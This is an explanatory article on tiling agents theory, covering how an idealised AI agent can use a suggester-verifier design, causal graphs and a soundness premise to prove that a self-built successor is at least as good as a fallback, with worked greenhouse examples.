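# Trusting a successor's expected-utility choices without predicting them: tiling agents in causal graphs

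## Approving an agent whose actions cannot be predicted

Tiling agents theory is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how an agent can justify building a more capable agent, or rewriting its own code into one, when it cannot predict what the new agent will do. Most of the work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The agents are idealised, and the results are mostly proofs about which designs such agents can approve. The agent that decides now is the *parent*, and the agent it builds or becomes is the *successor*.

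The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers switched it on without knowing which moves it would make or how Kasparov would reply, but they did know how it searched through possible continuations of a game. According to *Vingean reflection*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, this knowledge gave them an abstract but well-justified belief that the machine was "trying to win".

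Deep Blue's programmers could not have known exactly which moves it would make. As Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains, anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would play could play chess at least as well by making those moves. Programmers who want a program stronger than themselves therefore have to give up predicting it move by move. The stronger they believe the program to be, the surer they are that it will win, and the less sure they are of its next move.

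A reader's comment under that entry objects that a person could predict every move by executing Deep Blue's program by hand, on paper. This is true in principle, though the commenter grants that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. Likewise, nothing about the successor is unknowable in principle, but the parent has to decide long before it could finish the calculation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this observation the *Vingean principle* in 2013, after the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than they are. In agent design, this means a parent must be able to approve a more capable successor without knowing which actions the successor will take. Reasoning about a successor from its design rather than from its predicted actions is called *Vingean reflection*.

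Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that the problem matters because people may build a less capable system that goes on to create a superintelligent one, rather than specify the superintelligent system directly. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system reasoned about the second. Existing verification techniques could ensure that a "smart" military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. An artificial general running an entire war would be harder to verify, because it would come up with strategies that nobody listed beforehand.

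The problem also arises with a single machine. A chess program deciding whether to search for another minute has to expect that the extra search will help it win, without being able to predict what the search will find.

### Expected utility and backward induction

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers over its possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability.

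Suppose a parent manages a greenhouse and is considering a successor to do the watering. Tomorrow the successor will find the soil dry with probability 0.3 and damp with probability 0.7. The utilities are:

| Soil | Water | Don't water |
|---|---|---|
| Dry (0.3) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Damp (0.7) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A *policy* is a function from observations to actions, so two observations and two actions give four policies. Never watering has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62. Watering only when the soil is dry has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.83.

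The standard way to evaluate a plan that includes later decisions is *backward induction*, which works from the last decision to the first. For dry soil, the parent compares 0.9 with 0.2 and concludes that the successor will water. For damp soil, it compares 0.4 with 0.8 and concludes that the successor won't. To make its own decision, the parent then compares the resulting 0.83 with the value of not installing the successor.

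This calculation is correct, but it requires the parent to work out the successor's whole policy before making its own first choice. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a parent able to do this for every scenario would already know what its successor was going to do, in which case the successor would not be any smarter. The amount of computation also grows quickly. If the greenhouse decision recurs on 20 mornings and each choice can affect the later ones, there are 4²⁰ possible histories, about 1.1 trillion. This is a secondary problem, because even a fast method of computing every future choice would break the Vingean principle.

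In the abstract of *Vingean Reflection* (2015), which MIRI's *New report* reproduces, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares conclude that expected utility maximization, the common model of a rational agent, fails to reflect the principle. The constructions in this literature still judge actions by expected utility, but they drop the assumption that the parent calculates it case by case. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares give their agent a function EU(o, a), the expected utility of taking action a after making observation o, but do not assume that anything ever evaluates it. The agent has only the function's definition to reason about.

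The greenhouse shows how such reasoning can succeed. Suppose the parent knows only that the successor, whatever it observes, will do something at least as good as not watering. Then the utility is at least 0.2 on dry soil and at least 0.8 on damp soil, so the successor's expected utility is at least 0.62. The parent can derive this lower bound without knowing whether the successor will ever water anything, but the bound does not let it distinguish a successor with an expected utility of 0.83 from one with 0.62.

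### Observing a variable and setting it

To reason about installing a successor, the parent needs a model of the world that includes agents. According to *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the usual models instead separate the agent cleanly from its environment and have it act from outside, so it never has to reason about itself or its own parts. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) puts the agent inside the world by using a *causal graph*, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables directly influence which others.

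A graph of this kind separates two questions that ordinary probability runs together. Say the greenhouse has a warning lamp wired to a thermometer. Heat influences the lamp, and heat influences whether the plants wilt, but no arrow runs from the lamp to the plants:

lamp ← heat → wilting

Suppose the probability of a hot day is 0.3. The lamp lights on 90% of hot days and, because of faults, on 10% of other days. Plants wilt on 80% of hot days and 10% of other days. The overall probability of wilting is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

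Someone who walks in and sees the lamp lit has learned something about the heat. The lamp is lit on 34% of days (0.27 + 0.07), and 27 of those 34 points come from hot days. The probability of wilting, given the lit lamp, is (0.27 × 0.8 + 0.07 × 0.1) / 0.34, or about 0.66. Now suppose that the same person lights the lamp by hand. This does nothing to the heat, and the probability of wilting stays at 0.31. The *do-operator* marks the difference:

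- P(wilting | lamp = lit) ≈ 0.66
- P(wilting | do(lamp := lit)) = 0.31

In general, do(A := a) means that something outside the graph sets variable A to the value a, while everything upstream of A stays as it was. Distinguishing intervention from observation also helps in studying real systems. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) work through six typical questions an analyst might ask about an artificial agent, and show that observation without experiments cannot answer any of them.

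In Soares's setting an agent is a node in the graph. Arrows bring it an observation O, its policy turns that observation into an action A, and arrows lead from A to the parts of the world that the action affects. One of those parts may be another agent node, and in that case the parent's action can determine which policy runs there. The value of an action is

E[U | O = o, do(A := a)],

which reads: the expected utility, given that the agent has observed o and sets its action to a. The observation is evidence about the world, so it enters as something the agent has learned. The action enters through the do-operator because the agent must not treat its own choice as news about what lies upstream. An agent that made this mistake with the lamp would refuse to light it in order to save the plants.

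The do operator has a known weakness. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other. No arrow joins the players in the causal graph, so do(A := a) changes one player's move and holds the other's fixed, which makes betrayal look best. But identical programs always make the same move. Soares and Fallenstein therefore consider causal reasoning unsatisfactory, and they treat the right account of such cases as an open problem. Installing a successor is an easier case because the parent's influence on the successor does run along an arrow.

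### Theories, proofs and soundness

The greenhouse parent knew its successor would always do at least as well as not watering. In the early constructions, this kind of knowledge comes from proof.

A *formal theory* consists of an exactly specified language, a set of starting sentences (the axioms) and rules for deriving further sentences. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a simple program can check one line by line. The suggester-verifier design that Soares uses relies on this difference by having an untrusted component search for proofs and a simple checker decide what to accept.

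The notation T ⊢ φ means "theory T proves the sentence φ". For T, Fallenstein and Soares mostly have in mind ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough for nearly all of mathematics. A parent also has to reason about what its successor can prove, which requires a sentence in the formal language, written □_T φ, asserting that a proof of φ in T exists. A theory can prove or fail to prove this sentence, whereas T ⊢ φ is a statement about the theory made from outside the formal language.

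A theory is *sound* if it proves only true things. Soundness is stronger than consistency, which requires only that the theory never prove a contradiction. A theory with the axiom "the soil sensor is never wrong" may be consistent, but if the sensor sometimes fails, the theory is unsound, and an agent that acts on its theorems will sometimes overwater the plants.

To conclude "my successor's actions will be good" from "my successor will act only if it has a proof that the action is good", a parent needs to know that the successor's proofs are sound. But a sufficiently strong, consistent theory cannot prove its own soundness, a limit that researchers in this field call the Löbian obstacle.

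Nobody in this literature expects real agents to rely on proofs alone. Fallenstein and Soares call this "not a realistic assumption" but defend making it on two grounds. First, they argue that logic is well suited to describing source code, though not the physical world, and that a self-improving system that required very high confidence in a property of its next version would probably use it. Soares and Fallenstein add that people already use formal methods when they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software. Second, they argue that the difficulties found with proofs will probably have counterparts in systems that don't use them. This argument is less certain, although Fallenstein and Soares can point to one early probabilistic system that ran into nearly the same paradox as the proof-based ones.

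### What it means for an agent to tile

*Tiling* is an agent's approval of a successor of similar design, so that the design can repeat like tiles across a floor. Similarity matters because Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving agent to modify itself regularly but keep most of its architecture intact most of the time. They also treat leaving one's own code alone as a choice, so the agent that runs tomorrow is a successor even if its code is unchanged. An agent that cannot approve its own design therefore has a problem even before it tries to change itself.

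The Vingean principle appears in the mathematics as a rule about grammar. A successor's observations, internal states and actions may occur only inside quantifiers, phrases such as "for every observation". If π′ is the successor's policy and π′_fb is a default policy to compare it with, the parent may try to prove

for every observation o′: EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)).

In words, whatever the successor observes, its action is at least as good as the default. The parent may not rely on a list that gives the successor's action for dry soil, then for damp soil, and so on. This rule is a little weaker than it looks, because when the set of observations is finite, as it is in Soares's proof, a parent with enough time could establish the general statement by going through the list. The proof stays within the spirit of the principle because it derives its conclusion from the way the successor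 selects actions, so its length does not depend on the number of observations.

Soares does not want the parent to approve every successor, because many of the policies it could install are unsafe. Some safe policies have no proof of safety, so a parent of this kind will also reject some successors that would have served it well. Tiling is not evidence that the original design was good, since a parent with a badly chosen utility function can approve a successor with the same one.

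### From a 2013 draft to a research agenda

Yudkowsky announced the first paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, on 6 June 2013, according to the post index in LessWrong's *tiling agents*. In it, he and Herreshoff described the problem for agents that act on proofs. In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares gave a proof for an agent that makes one observation and takes one action. They left the environment abstract and assumed that the parent could prove a few convenient facts about it. Soares's report, dated May 2014, shows that the parent can prove those facts when the environment is a causal graph with a certain structure. The report came out only on 16 December, when MIRI announced it in *New report* (2014).

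By then tiling was part of a larger research programme. Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda includes the technical problem of Vingean reflection, which is how agents can reason reliably about smarter agents without violating the Vingean principle. Proof-based agents remained the main setting for some time. Stuart Armstrong had remarked in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not construct one that tiles. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch tiling results for agents that choose by maximizing expected utility.

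## An untrusted proposer, a proof checker and a default policy

The agent in the model of Fallenstein and Soares makes one observation o and takes one action a. It has three parts. A *suggester* looks for good actions and for proofs that they are good, and it may be as complicated as its programmers like. A *verifier* checks the proofs. A *fallback policy*, written π_fb, supplies a default action for every possible observation. Once the programmers have chosen a formal theory T, such as ZFC, the agent works as follows:

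1. It observes o.
2. It runs the suggester on o. The suggester returns either an error or an action a with a supposed proof.
3. The verifier checks whether this is a valid proof, in T, of the sentence EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)).
4. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. In every other case it takes the fallback action π_fb(o).

The sentence in step 3 is the *target theorem*, a term that Schmidhuber used in *Gödel Machines* (2003) for a similar purpose. It means that, given what the agent has observed, the expected utility of the proposed action is at least that of the fallback action.

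In the greenhouse example, the agent now does the watering itself, and its fallback is "don't water". The utilities are the same as before. When the soil is dry, the suggester can propose watering and prove that 0.9 ≥ 0.2. When the soil is damp, a faulty suggester might still propose watering, but no sound theory proves that 0.4 ≥ 0.8, so the verifier rejects the proposal and the agent doesn't water.

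A bad suggester can therefore make the agent miss opportunities, but it cannot make the agent take an action that is worse than the fallback, so the programmers only have to trust the small part of the agent. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) gives the whole agent in three lines of pseudocode. Kumar and Fallenstein tried to build one in Botworld, a simulated grid world whose robots can construct, inspect, destroy and reprogram other robots, and to prove by machine that it worked.

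The three lines took a lot of work. Even running the suggester was awkward, because there was not yet a fully verified way for one program to run another that it receives as data. The implementers instead spliced the suggester's code into the agent's. By 2017 they had a partial proof that the agent was correct. They estimated that a finished self-improving agent would take 4 person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the tools it needed.

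Programmers used this division of labour long before anyone applied it to successors. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) traces it to LCF, a theorem-proving system of the 1970s in which an untrusted front end produces evidence and a small trusted checker validates it. Amin applies the pattern to programs that can modify the interpreter running them. The proposer may be a language model, which must supply a proof with each change. In one demonstration, the checker accepts a change that makes the expression (2 3 4) multiply its numbers and evaluate to 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. It rejects a change that would double every numeric result. Amin's checker tests whether a change preserves the old behaviour, whereas the suggester-verifier agent judges by expected utility.

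### An expected utility that nobody calculates

The function EU contains nearly everything the agent knows about its environment, but the agent never evaluates it. EU only needs a definition in the language of set theory, while the suggester and the fallback policy must be runnable programs.

The suggester can compare two quantities in a proof without calculating either. Suppose two watering schedules deliver the same water to the same plants at the same times, but one uses less electricity, and the utility function counts a lower bill as better. The expected utility of each schedule might depend on a whole summer's weather, but the suggester can prove that the cheaper schedule is at least as good because the weather affects both equally.

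This gives the agent a chance of approving a successor without backward induction, because proving an inequality may require only a general fact about how the successor chooses.

The programmers still have to write the definition in full. In the Botworld project, the suggester's proof had to include a formal copy of Botworld and the utility function on Botworld games. Kumar and Fallenstein found that the running time of their existing software for this kind of reasoning grew faster than the number of definitions.

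With Soares's causal-graph expression for expected utility, the target theorem becomes

E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := π_fb(o))].

### At least as good as the fallback

Let π be the agent's whole policy, with the suggester, verifier and fallback all included. Fallenstein and Soares argue that, for every observation o,

EU(o, π(o)) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)).

There are two cases:

- The agent takes the fallback action. Then both sides are the same number.
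- The agent takes an action that the suggester proposed. Then the verifier has accepted a proof of the inequality in T, and if T is sound, the inequality is true.

The argument makes no assumption about the suggester, which could be a mathematician or a random text generator. It does depend heavily on T, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, and a suggester that found the contradiction could get the verifier to accept any action. People who trust T can accept the argument from outside the theory, but an agent applying it to a successor has to carry it out inside a formal theory, where the Löbian obstacle arises.

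Even a perfectly sound theory doesn't guarantee that the agent takes the best action. Suppose the greenhouse agent can also mist the plants lightly, and that misting is worth 0.5 on dry soil, where doing nothing is worth 0.2. A suggester that proposes misting can prove 0.5 ≥ 0.2, and the agent mists, although watering would have been worth 0.9. If the agent mists on dry soil and does nothing on damp soil, its expected utility is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.71. That is better than the 0.62 it would get by always doing nothing, but worse than the 0.83 it would get by watering on dry soil. This kind of agent is a *meliorizer*, which acts on a proposal only if it has been shown to be at least as good as the fallback. A *maximizer* takes the action that it calculates has the highest expected utility, so it would have watered.

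The guarantee is also weak when the fallback is poor. In a heat wave, a fallback of keeping the greenhouse vents shut might be worth only 0.05, so almost any proposal would pass the test, even opening one vent by a centimetre.

Fallenstein and Soares suggest starting with "do nothing" as the default policy, since it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. They connect the design to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's goal of an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The default policy is supposed to keep the AI from being destructive, while the proposer is supposed to make it beneficial.

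The second half needs more than the target theorem, however, because the theorem compares expected utilities. If doing nothing is worth 0.5, a plan with a 95% chance of 0.6 and a 5% chance of 0 has an expected utility of 0.57 and passes. Whether the agent avoids small risks of disaster depends on how its utility function scores disasters, which the verifier does not evaluate.

### Changing its own program as an ordinary action

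So far the actions have been things like watering. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an action also specifies the agent's internal state afterwards, including the program it will run next. Rewriting its own program is therefore another action that the target theorem covers, so the agent needs no special rule for it.

This view of agents comes from Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In models that keep the agent outside its environment, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, nothing in the environment can affect the agent's program.

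Orseau and Ring remove this separation in two stages. They first move the agent's program and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines which program it actually gets, and this may be a different one, for instance because a person has edited it. They then let the environment do the agent's computing as well, so that the agent has no more computing power than the world provides. At this point they no longer need a separate exchange of actions and observations. The environment just turns each program into the next, and the value of a history of programs is

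V(π_<t) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_<t) · [γ_t · u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)], summed over every possible π_t.

Here π_t is the agent's program at time t, π_<t is the sequence of programs before it, and π_1:t is the sequence up to and including it. The environment produces π_t after π_<t with probability ρ(π_t | π_<t). The function u assigns a utility to the history so far, and γ_t is the weight on time t. The only choice left is the first program, π_1, and the optimal agent is the one with the highest value among programs up to some maximum length.

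One example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The agent begins as a square of cells, and the utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, called its heart, survives. Moving patterns called gliders can drift in from outside and destroy the heart, so the best first program keeps the heart intact for the longest expected time.

Fallenstein and Soares reduce all this to a single decision. The definition of EU(o, a) covers everything that happens after the action, including what the agent's later versions do. AIXI assumes that its future versions will maximize expected utility. An embedded agent can't assume this, because its future versions are part of the world, so it has to prove that they will behave well enough.

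### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is an earlier design for a program that rewrites itself only when it has a proof. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. The searcher systematically generates pairs of a rewriting program and a proof, looking for a proof that running the rewriting program now would give higher utility than leaving the machine's code as it is. When it finds one, the machine runs that program, which may replace any part of the code, including the searcher.

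"Leaving the code as it is" means continuing the search, so the utility of that choice already accounts for any better rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is better than waiting for another. This assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. The machine may still never find a rewrite it can prove useful. Schmidhuber concedes this limitation but isn't worried by it, since people couldn't do much without a proof either.

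The machine is nearly a suggester-verifier agent. The difference is its fallback, which is to remain a Gödel machine, with the same fallback again at the next step and so on without end. Fallenstein and Soares argue that this difference is enough to stop their proof from working. To show that watering beats not watering, an agent needs to know what happens to dry plants. To show that a rewrite beats remaining itself, a Gödel machine needs an upper limit on how well it would do if it stayed the same, and it has trouble getting one:

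1. If the machine's theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.
2. The machine therefore can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent and proves every sentence.
3. In that case, its suggester might happen to produce a proof that exploits the contradiction, and its verifier would accept it.
4. The policy that came with this proof might, by luck, be an optimal one.
5. So the machine cannot prove that staying the same would turn out worse than the rewrite.

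The proof is blocked because an inconsistent verifier might, by luck, approve something good, which would make the fallback harder to beat. It could equally approve something terrible, but that would only make the fallback easier to beat. A fallback such as "don't water" avoids this problem because what happens to the plants doesn't depend on which sentences T can prove.

Fallenstein and Soares state this argument for actions that are "strictly better" than the fallback, although their own target theorem uses ≥. Gödel machines can use the weaker condition too. Schmidhuber, in a follow-up paper also titled *Gödel Machines*, describes a version that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change will not make things worse. This helps only a little. A rewrite would pass if its expected utility were provably 1, the maximum, or if it provably made no difference to the outcome. For most other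 useful rewrites, the machine would still have to prove that an unchanged version of itself wouldn't do better by luck.

Schmidhuber offers an example that looks easy, doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. He suggests that it may be simple to prove this is worth the negligible time the change takes, whatever the exact utilities are. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if they are good, and a machine that cannot prove its theory consistent seems to have no general way of showing that they will be. It could check in advance everything that a short search would produce, but this would take about as long as the search.

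More recent systems named after the Gödel machine no longer require proofs. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a program that repeatedly edits its own code and tests each new version on coding benchmarks, because proving that most changes are beneficial "is impossible in practice". Systems like this usually build on the versions with the best scores. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumes versions with higher scores now are better starting points for later changes. The two-case argument does not apply to such systems, because a version can do well on every benchmark and still be worse than its predecessor at something the benchmarks don't measure.

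## The proof that a parent can approve a similar successor in a causal graph

Soares shows how a suggester-verifier agent can justify building another of its kind when both agents are nodes in a causal graph. If the parent's theory can prove four facts about the successor and its place in the graph, it can also prove the target theorem for the action of building the successor.

### A node that the parent can program

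The parent occupies node A and receives its observation from node O. Soares assumes that the possible observations and actions are finite in number and that the parent's policy π is deterministic. This setup also covers an agent with several sensors, because a combination of readings can count as one observation.

The successor occupies a node A′. It makes an observation O′ and has its own finite set of actions:

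O → A → A′ ← O′

Further arrows lead from A′ to the things the successor can affect.

In the greenhouse, A′ might be a blank controller wired to the roof vents, and O′ the reading of a humidity sensor. One of the parent's possible actions is to load a program π′ onto the controller, which then sets the vents to π′(o′) whenever the sensor reads o′. A′ stands for both the node and its action, so A′ = π′(O′) means that the vents take the setting π′ prescribes for the current reading. A′ is a *programmable node*, a node where the parent can install a policy of its choice through its action.

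The parent chooses a function from humidity to vent settings rather than a single setting, and arrows in a causal graph don't usually carry functions. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, describes a way to represent this choice. Normally a fixed function determines each variable from the variables with arrows into it and a random disturbance. Pearl adds a node with an arrow into the variable, and the added node's value selects which function applies. The intervention do(X := x) is the simplest case, where the selected function is a constant. Loading a program is a more complex case because the new function still depends on humidity. In Soares's graph the added node is A, so an agent inside the graph selects the function.

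To load π′, the parent needs a proof of the target theorem for that action, just as it would for watering. Soares writes E_oa[…] for an expectation calculated on the basis that the parent has observed o and sets its action to a, and P_oa[…] for the corresponding probability. The target theorem is then

E_oa[U] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := π_fb(o))].

In the prose, Soares describes the action as giving "more" expected utility than the fallback, but the formula requires only at least as much. The parent can therefore approve a successor that turns out to be no better than leaving things alone, as long as it is provably no worse.

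### What the parent's theory has to prove

Let T be the theory in which the parent's verifier checks proofs, and T′ the theory in which the successor's verifier does. T must prove all four premises. Their truth alone is not enough, because even a perfectly reliable controller is no use to the parent if T cannot prove that it is reliable.

The *architecture premise* is that the successor departs from its fallback only when there is a proof in favour of doing so. For every observation o′ and action a′, if π′(o′) = a′, then either

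a′ = π′_fb(o′)

or

□_T′ ( E_oa[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := a′)] ≥ E_oa[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′_fb(o′))] ).

The second formula means that T′ proves the action is at least as good as the successor's fallback action, given what the successor has observed. If the successor is an ordinary suggester-verifier agent, the parent can establish the premise by inspecting its code, because the verifier allows only actions that meet this condition. The parent does not have to understand the successor's suggester.

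Soares requires only that the successor satisfy this condition, so its code can differ from the parent's. For example, a controller that searched for proofs once, at the factory, and stored the approved vent settings in a lookup table would qualify. But the successor's proofs must be about the parent's utility function U and the same expectations E_oa, and so the same model of the world.

The *fallback premise* compares the two default policies:

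E_oa[U | do(A′ := π′_fb(O′))] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := π_fb(o))].

On the left, the parent installs the successor, which then follows its fallback whatever it observes. On the right, the parent follows its own fallback and may never build a successor. The left side includes the effects of the parent's action, so it counts the cost of the controller as well as the work the controller does.

To prove this premise, the parent may have to predict each action π′_fb would take. This is compatible with the Vingean principle, because the fallback is a simple default program and the successor will usually take other actions. The parent can know that the controller would leave the vents half open by default without knowing what its suggester will propose.

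The third requirement, the *soundness premise*, is the soundness schema for T′. For every formula φ with a blank for one natural number, T must prove

for every n: □_T′ φ(n) → φ(n).

This means that if T′ proves a formula of this form about a particular number, the formula is true of that number. This premise is demanding because the Löbian obstacle prevents a consistent T from proving it when T′ is T itself.

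Finally, the parent has to be able to put π′ where it wants it. The *installation premise* is

P[A′ = π′(O′) | O = o, do(A := a)] = 1.

The proof assumes that if the parent observes o and does a, the successor's node will behave as π′ with probability 1. This premise fails, however good π′ is, if the controller's memory is read-only or if action a loads some other program. Soares regards certainty as a very strong requirement for most realistic environments and relaxes it later in the report. In the grid world Botworld, though, a robot that knows the rules well enough can prove the premise about a robot it can build.

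### From the premises to the target theorem

The parent wants a lower bound on E_oa[U], the expected utility of installing the successor. T proves every line of the derivation that follows.

**1. Replace the successor by its policy.**

E_oa[U] = E_oa[U | do(A′ := π′(O′))]

The left side describes how the world would run after the parent's action. On the right side, an intervention forces the successor's node to follow π′. By the installation premise, the node already follows π′ with probability 1, so the intervention changes nothing. This step puts the successor's behaviour inside a do-operator, so T can evaluate what would have happened if the successor had taken its fallback action instead.

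**2. Split by what the successor may observe.**

E_oa[U | do(A′ := π′(O′))] = Σ P_oa[O′ = o′] · E_oa[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′(o′))], summed over every o′.

This is an average over the successor's observations, weighted by their probabilities. Pearl derives the same formula for any policy that sets one variable as a function of others. The formula holds because the variables the policy responds to cannot be downstream of the variable it sets. The controller reads the humidity before it moves the vents, so its choice of setting cannot change the probability of that reading. The parent's action can change that probability, since loading the program might involve opening the greenhouse door, which could dry the air. The probabilities P_oa account for this because they are calculated with the parent's action in place.

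In their earlier version of the proof, Fallenstein and Soares had to assume a formula like this one. They assumed that there was some probability distribution over the successor's observations and some function EU′ giving the value of its actions, and that T could prove the equation connecting these to the parent's expected utility. In the causal graph, all of these quantities are conditional probabilities and expectations from a single model, and the equation follows from the model's structure. MIRI announced the report as simplifying the conditions for tiling, and this is probably the clearest simplification.

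**3. Apply soundness to each inequality.**

Let φ(o′, a′) be the inequality that the successor's verifier checks:

E_oa[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := a′)] ≥ E_oa[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′_fb(o′))].

By the soundness premise, T proves that if T′ proves φ(o′, a′), then φ(o′, a′) is true. By the architecture premise, T proves that the successor either takes its fallback action or takes an action for which T′ proves φ. If it takes the fallback action, the two sides of the inequality are the same number. If it takes another action, the inequality is true because T′ proves it. Therefore

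for every o′: E_oa[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′(o′))] ≥ E_oa[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′_fb(o′))].

This is the two-case argument that people use to justify a suggester-verifier agent, except that now T carries it out about the successor.

The successor's action, π′(o′), appears here only inside "for every o′", which meets Arbital's requirement for work on tiling agents. T has not proved what the controller will do in humid air, or even whether it will follow its fallback there. Soares introduces this step by saying that, for each observation, T either proves that the successor follows its fallback or proves that T′ has the required proof. That is more than the architecture premise supplies. The derivation needs only that one case or the other always holds. To learn which case holds for a given observation, the parent would generally have to work through the successor's computation, which the proof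 is meant to avoid.

**4. Sum over the observations.**

Multiplying each inequality by the probability of its observation and adding up the results gives

Σ P_oa[O′ = o′] · E_oa[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′(o′))] ≥ Σ P_oa[O′ = o′] · E_oa[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′_fb(o′))].

The left side is the average from step 2. The right side is the same kind of average for the successor's fallback policy, so T can run step 2 in reverse and write the result without sums:

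E_oa[U | do(A′ := π′(O′))] ≥ E_oa[U | do(A′ := π′_fb(O′))].

**5. Compare the fallbacks.**

By the fallback premise, the right side is at least E[U | O = o, do(A := π_fb(o))]. By step 1, the left side is E_oa[U]. Putting these together,

E_oa[U] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := π_fb(o))],

which is the target theorem.

If the controller could program a third agent, it could approve that agent by the same argument, provided that T′ proves the four premises about it. The fallback and soundness premises apply again at each handover. The fallback premise keeps the guaranteed expected utility from falling from one generation to the next, but the soundness premise is much harder to satisfy repeatedly.

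### Why the sets are finite

The soundness premise is about formulas with a blank for a natural number, while the inequality in step 3 is about an observation and an action. T can apply the premise to the inequality only if each observation-action pair has a number. With 10 possible humidity readings and 5 vent settings, T can number the 50 pairs from 0 to 49. Fallenstein and Soares handle this mismatch the same way.

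The set of observations can be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered. This excludes a sensor whose reading could be any real number, since there are more real numbers than natural numbers. A proof must also contain a name for the particular observation and action it concerns, and most real numbers have no finite name.

Finite sets also simplify steps 2 and 4, because the averages are ordinary sums and each observation can have a positive probability. If humidity varied continuously, any exact reading would typically have probability zero, and an expectation given that reading would need a more careful definition. The restriction matters little in practice, because a real sensor reports a limited number of digits.

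### A worked example: 0.54 against 0.50

Suppose the parent's fallback, leaving the greenhouse without a vent controller, is worth 0.50. If the parent installs the controller, the sensor will report humid air (o1) with probability 0.6 or dry air (o2) with probability 0.4. The controller's own fallback is to keep the vents half open, which is worth 0.5 in humid air and 0.6 in dry air. These values include the cost of the controller.

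| Successor observes | Probability | Value of its fallback | Value of the action it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humid air (o1) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Dry air (o2) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The parent doesn't know the last column, but it can calculate that the controller's fallback is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54. This is at least 0.50, so the fallback premise holds. If T also proves the other three premises, the target theorem follows and the parent installs the controller.

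Later the air turns humid, and the controller's suggester finds that opening the vents in stages is worth 0.8. It proves that 0.8 ≥ 0.5, and the controller's verifier accepts the proof. In dry air the suggester finds nothing better than the fallback. The expected utility of installing the controller was therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72 all along. The parent could not have foreseen the extra 0.18, because it didn't know that opening the vents in stages would work, but its proof didn't depend on this gain.

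Without the soundness premise, T′ could be unsound, and the controller might "prove" that shutting the vents in humid air is at least as good as keeping them half open, when shutting them is worth only 0.1. The controller's expected utility would then be 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30, well below what the parent could have had by not building it.

The weights in step 4 also have to be the same for both policies. A policy worth 0.52 in humid air and 0.6 in dry air would be at least as good as the controller's fallback in each case. But if following it made the reading humid every time, its average would be 0.52, less than the fallback's 0.54. The graph rules this out by placing the reading upstream of the controller's action.

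Now suppose that keeping the vents half open in humid air is worth only 0.4. The average for the controller's fallback drops to 0.48, and the fallback premise fails. The suggester would still find the plan worth 0.8, and the controller would still have an expected utility of 0.72, but the parent can no longer approve the controller by this argument. Approval by this argument depends on how good the successor's default is, not on the successor's skill. The parent might prove the target theorem in another way, such as by working out that the controller will find the plan, but then it would be predicting the successor's action.

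This causes trouble for the most cautious default, "do nothing". Suppose both the parent and the controller have this default, and installing the controller lowers utility by 0.01. An installed controller that does nothing is then worth 0.49, against 0.50 for not building one, so the fallback premise fails. For the premise to hold when the parent's fallback is to do nothing, either building the successor must not lower utility overall, or the successor's default must make up the loss. An agent rewriting its own software may meet this condition easily, but one that must build new hardware may not.

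### Permission is not preference

The target theorem shows that the parent is permitted to build the successor, but not that doing so is its best option. The parent is a meliorizer, so it would be allowed to install a controller worth 0.72 even if it could get 0.75 by running the vents itself.

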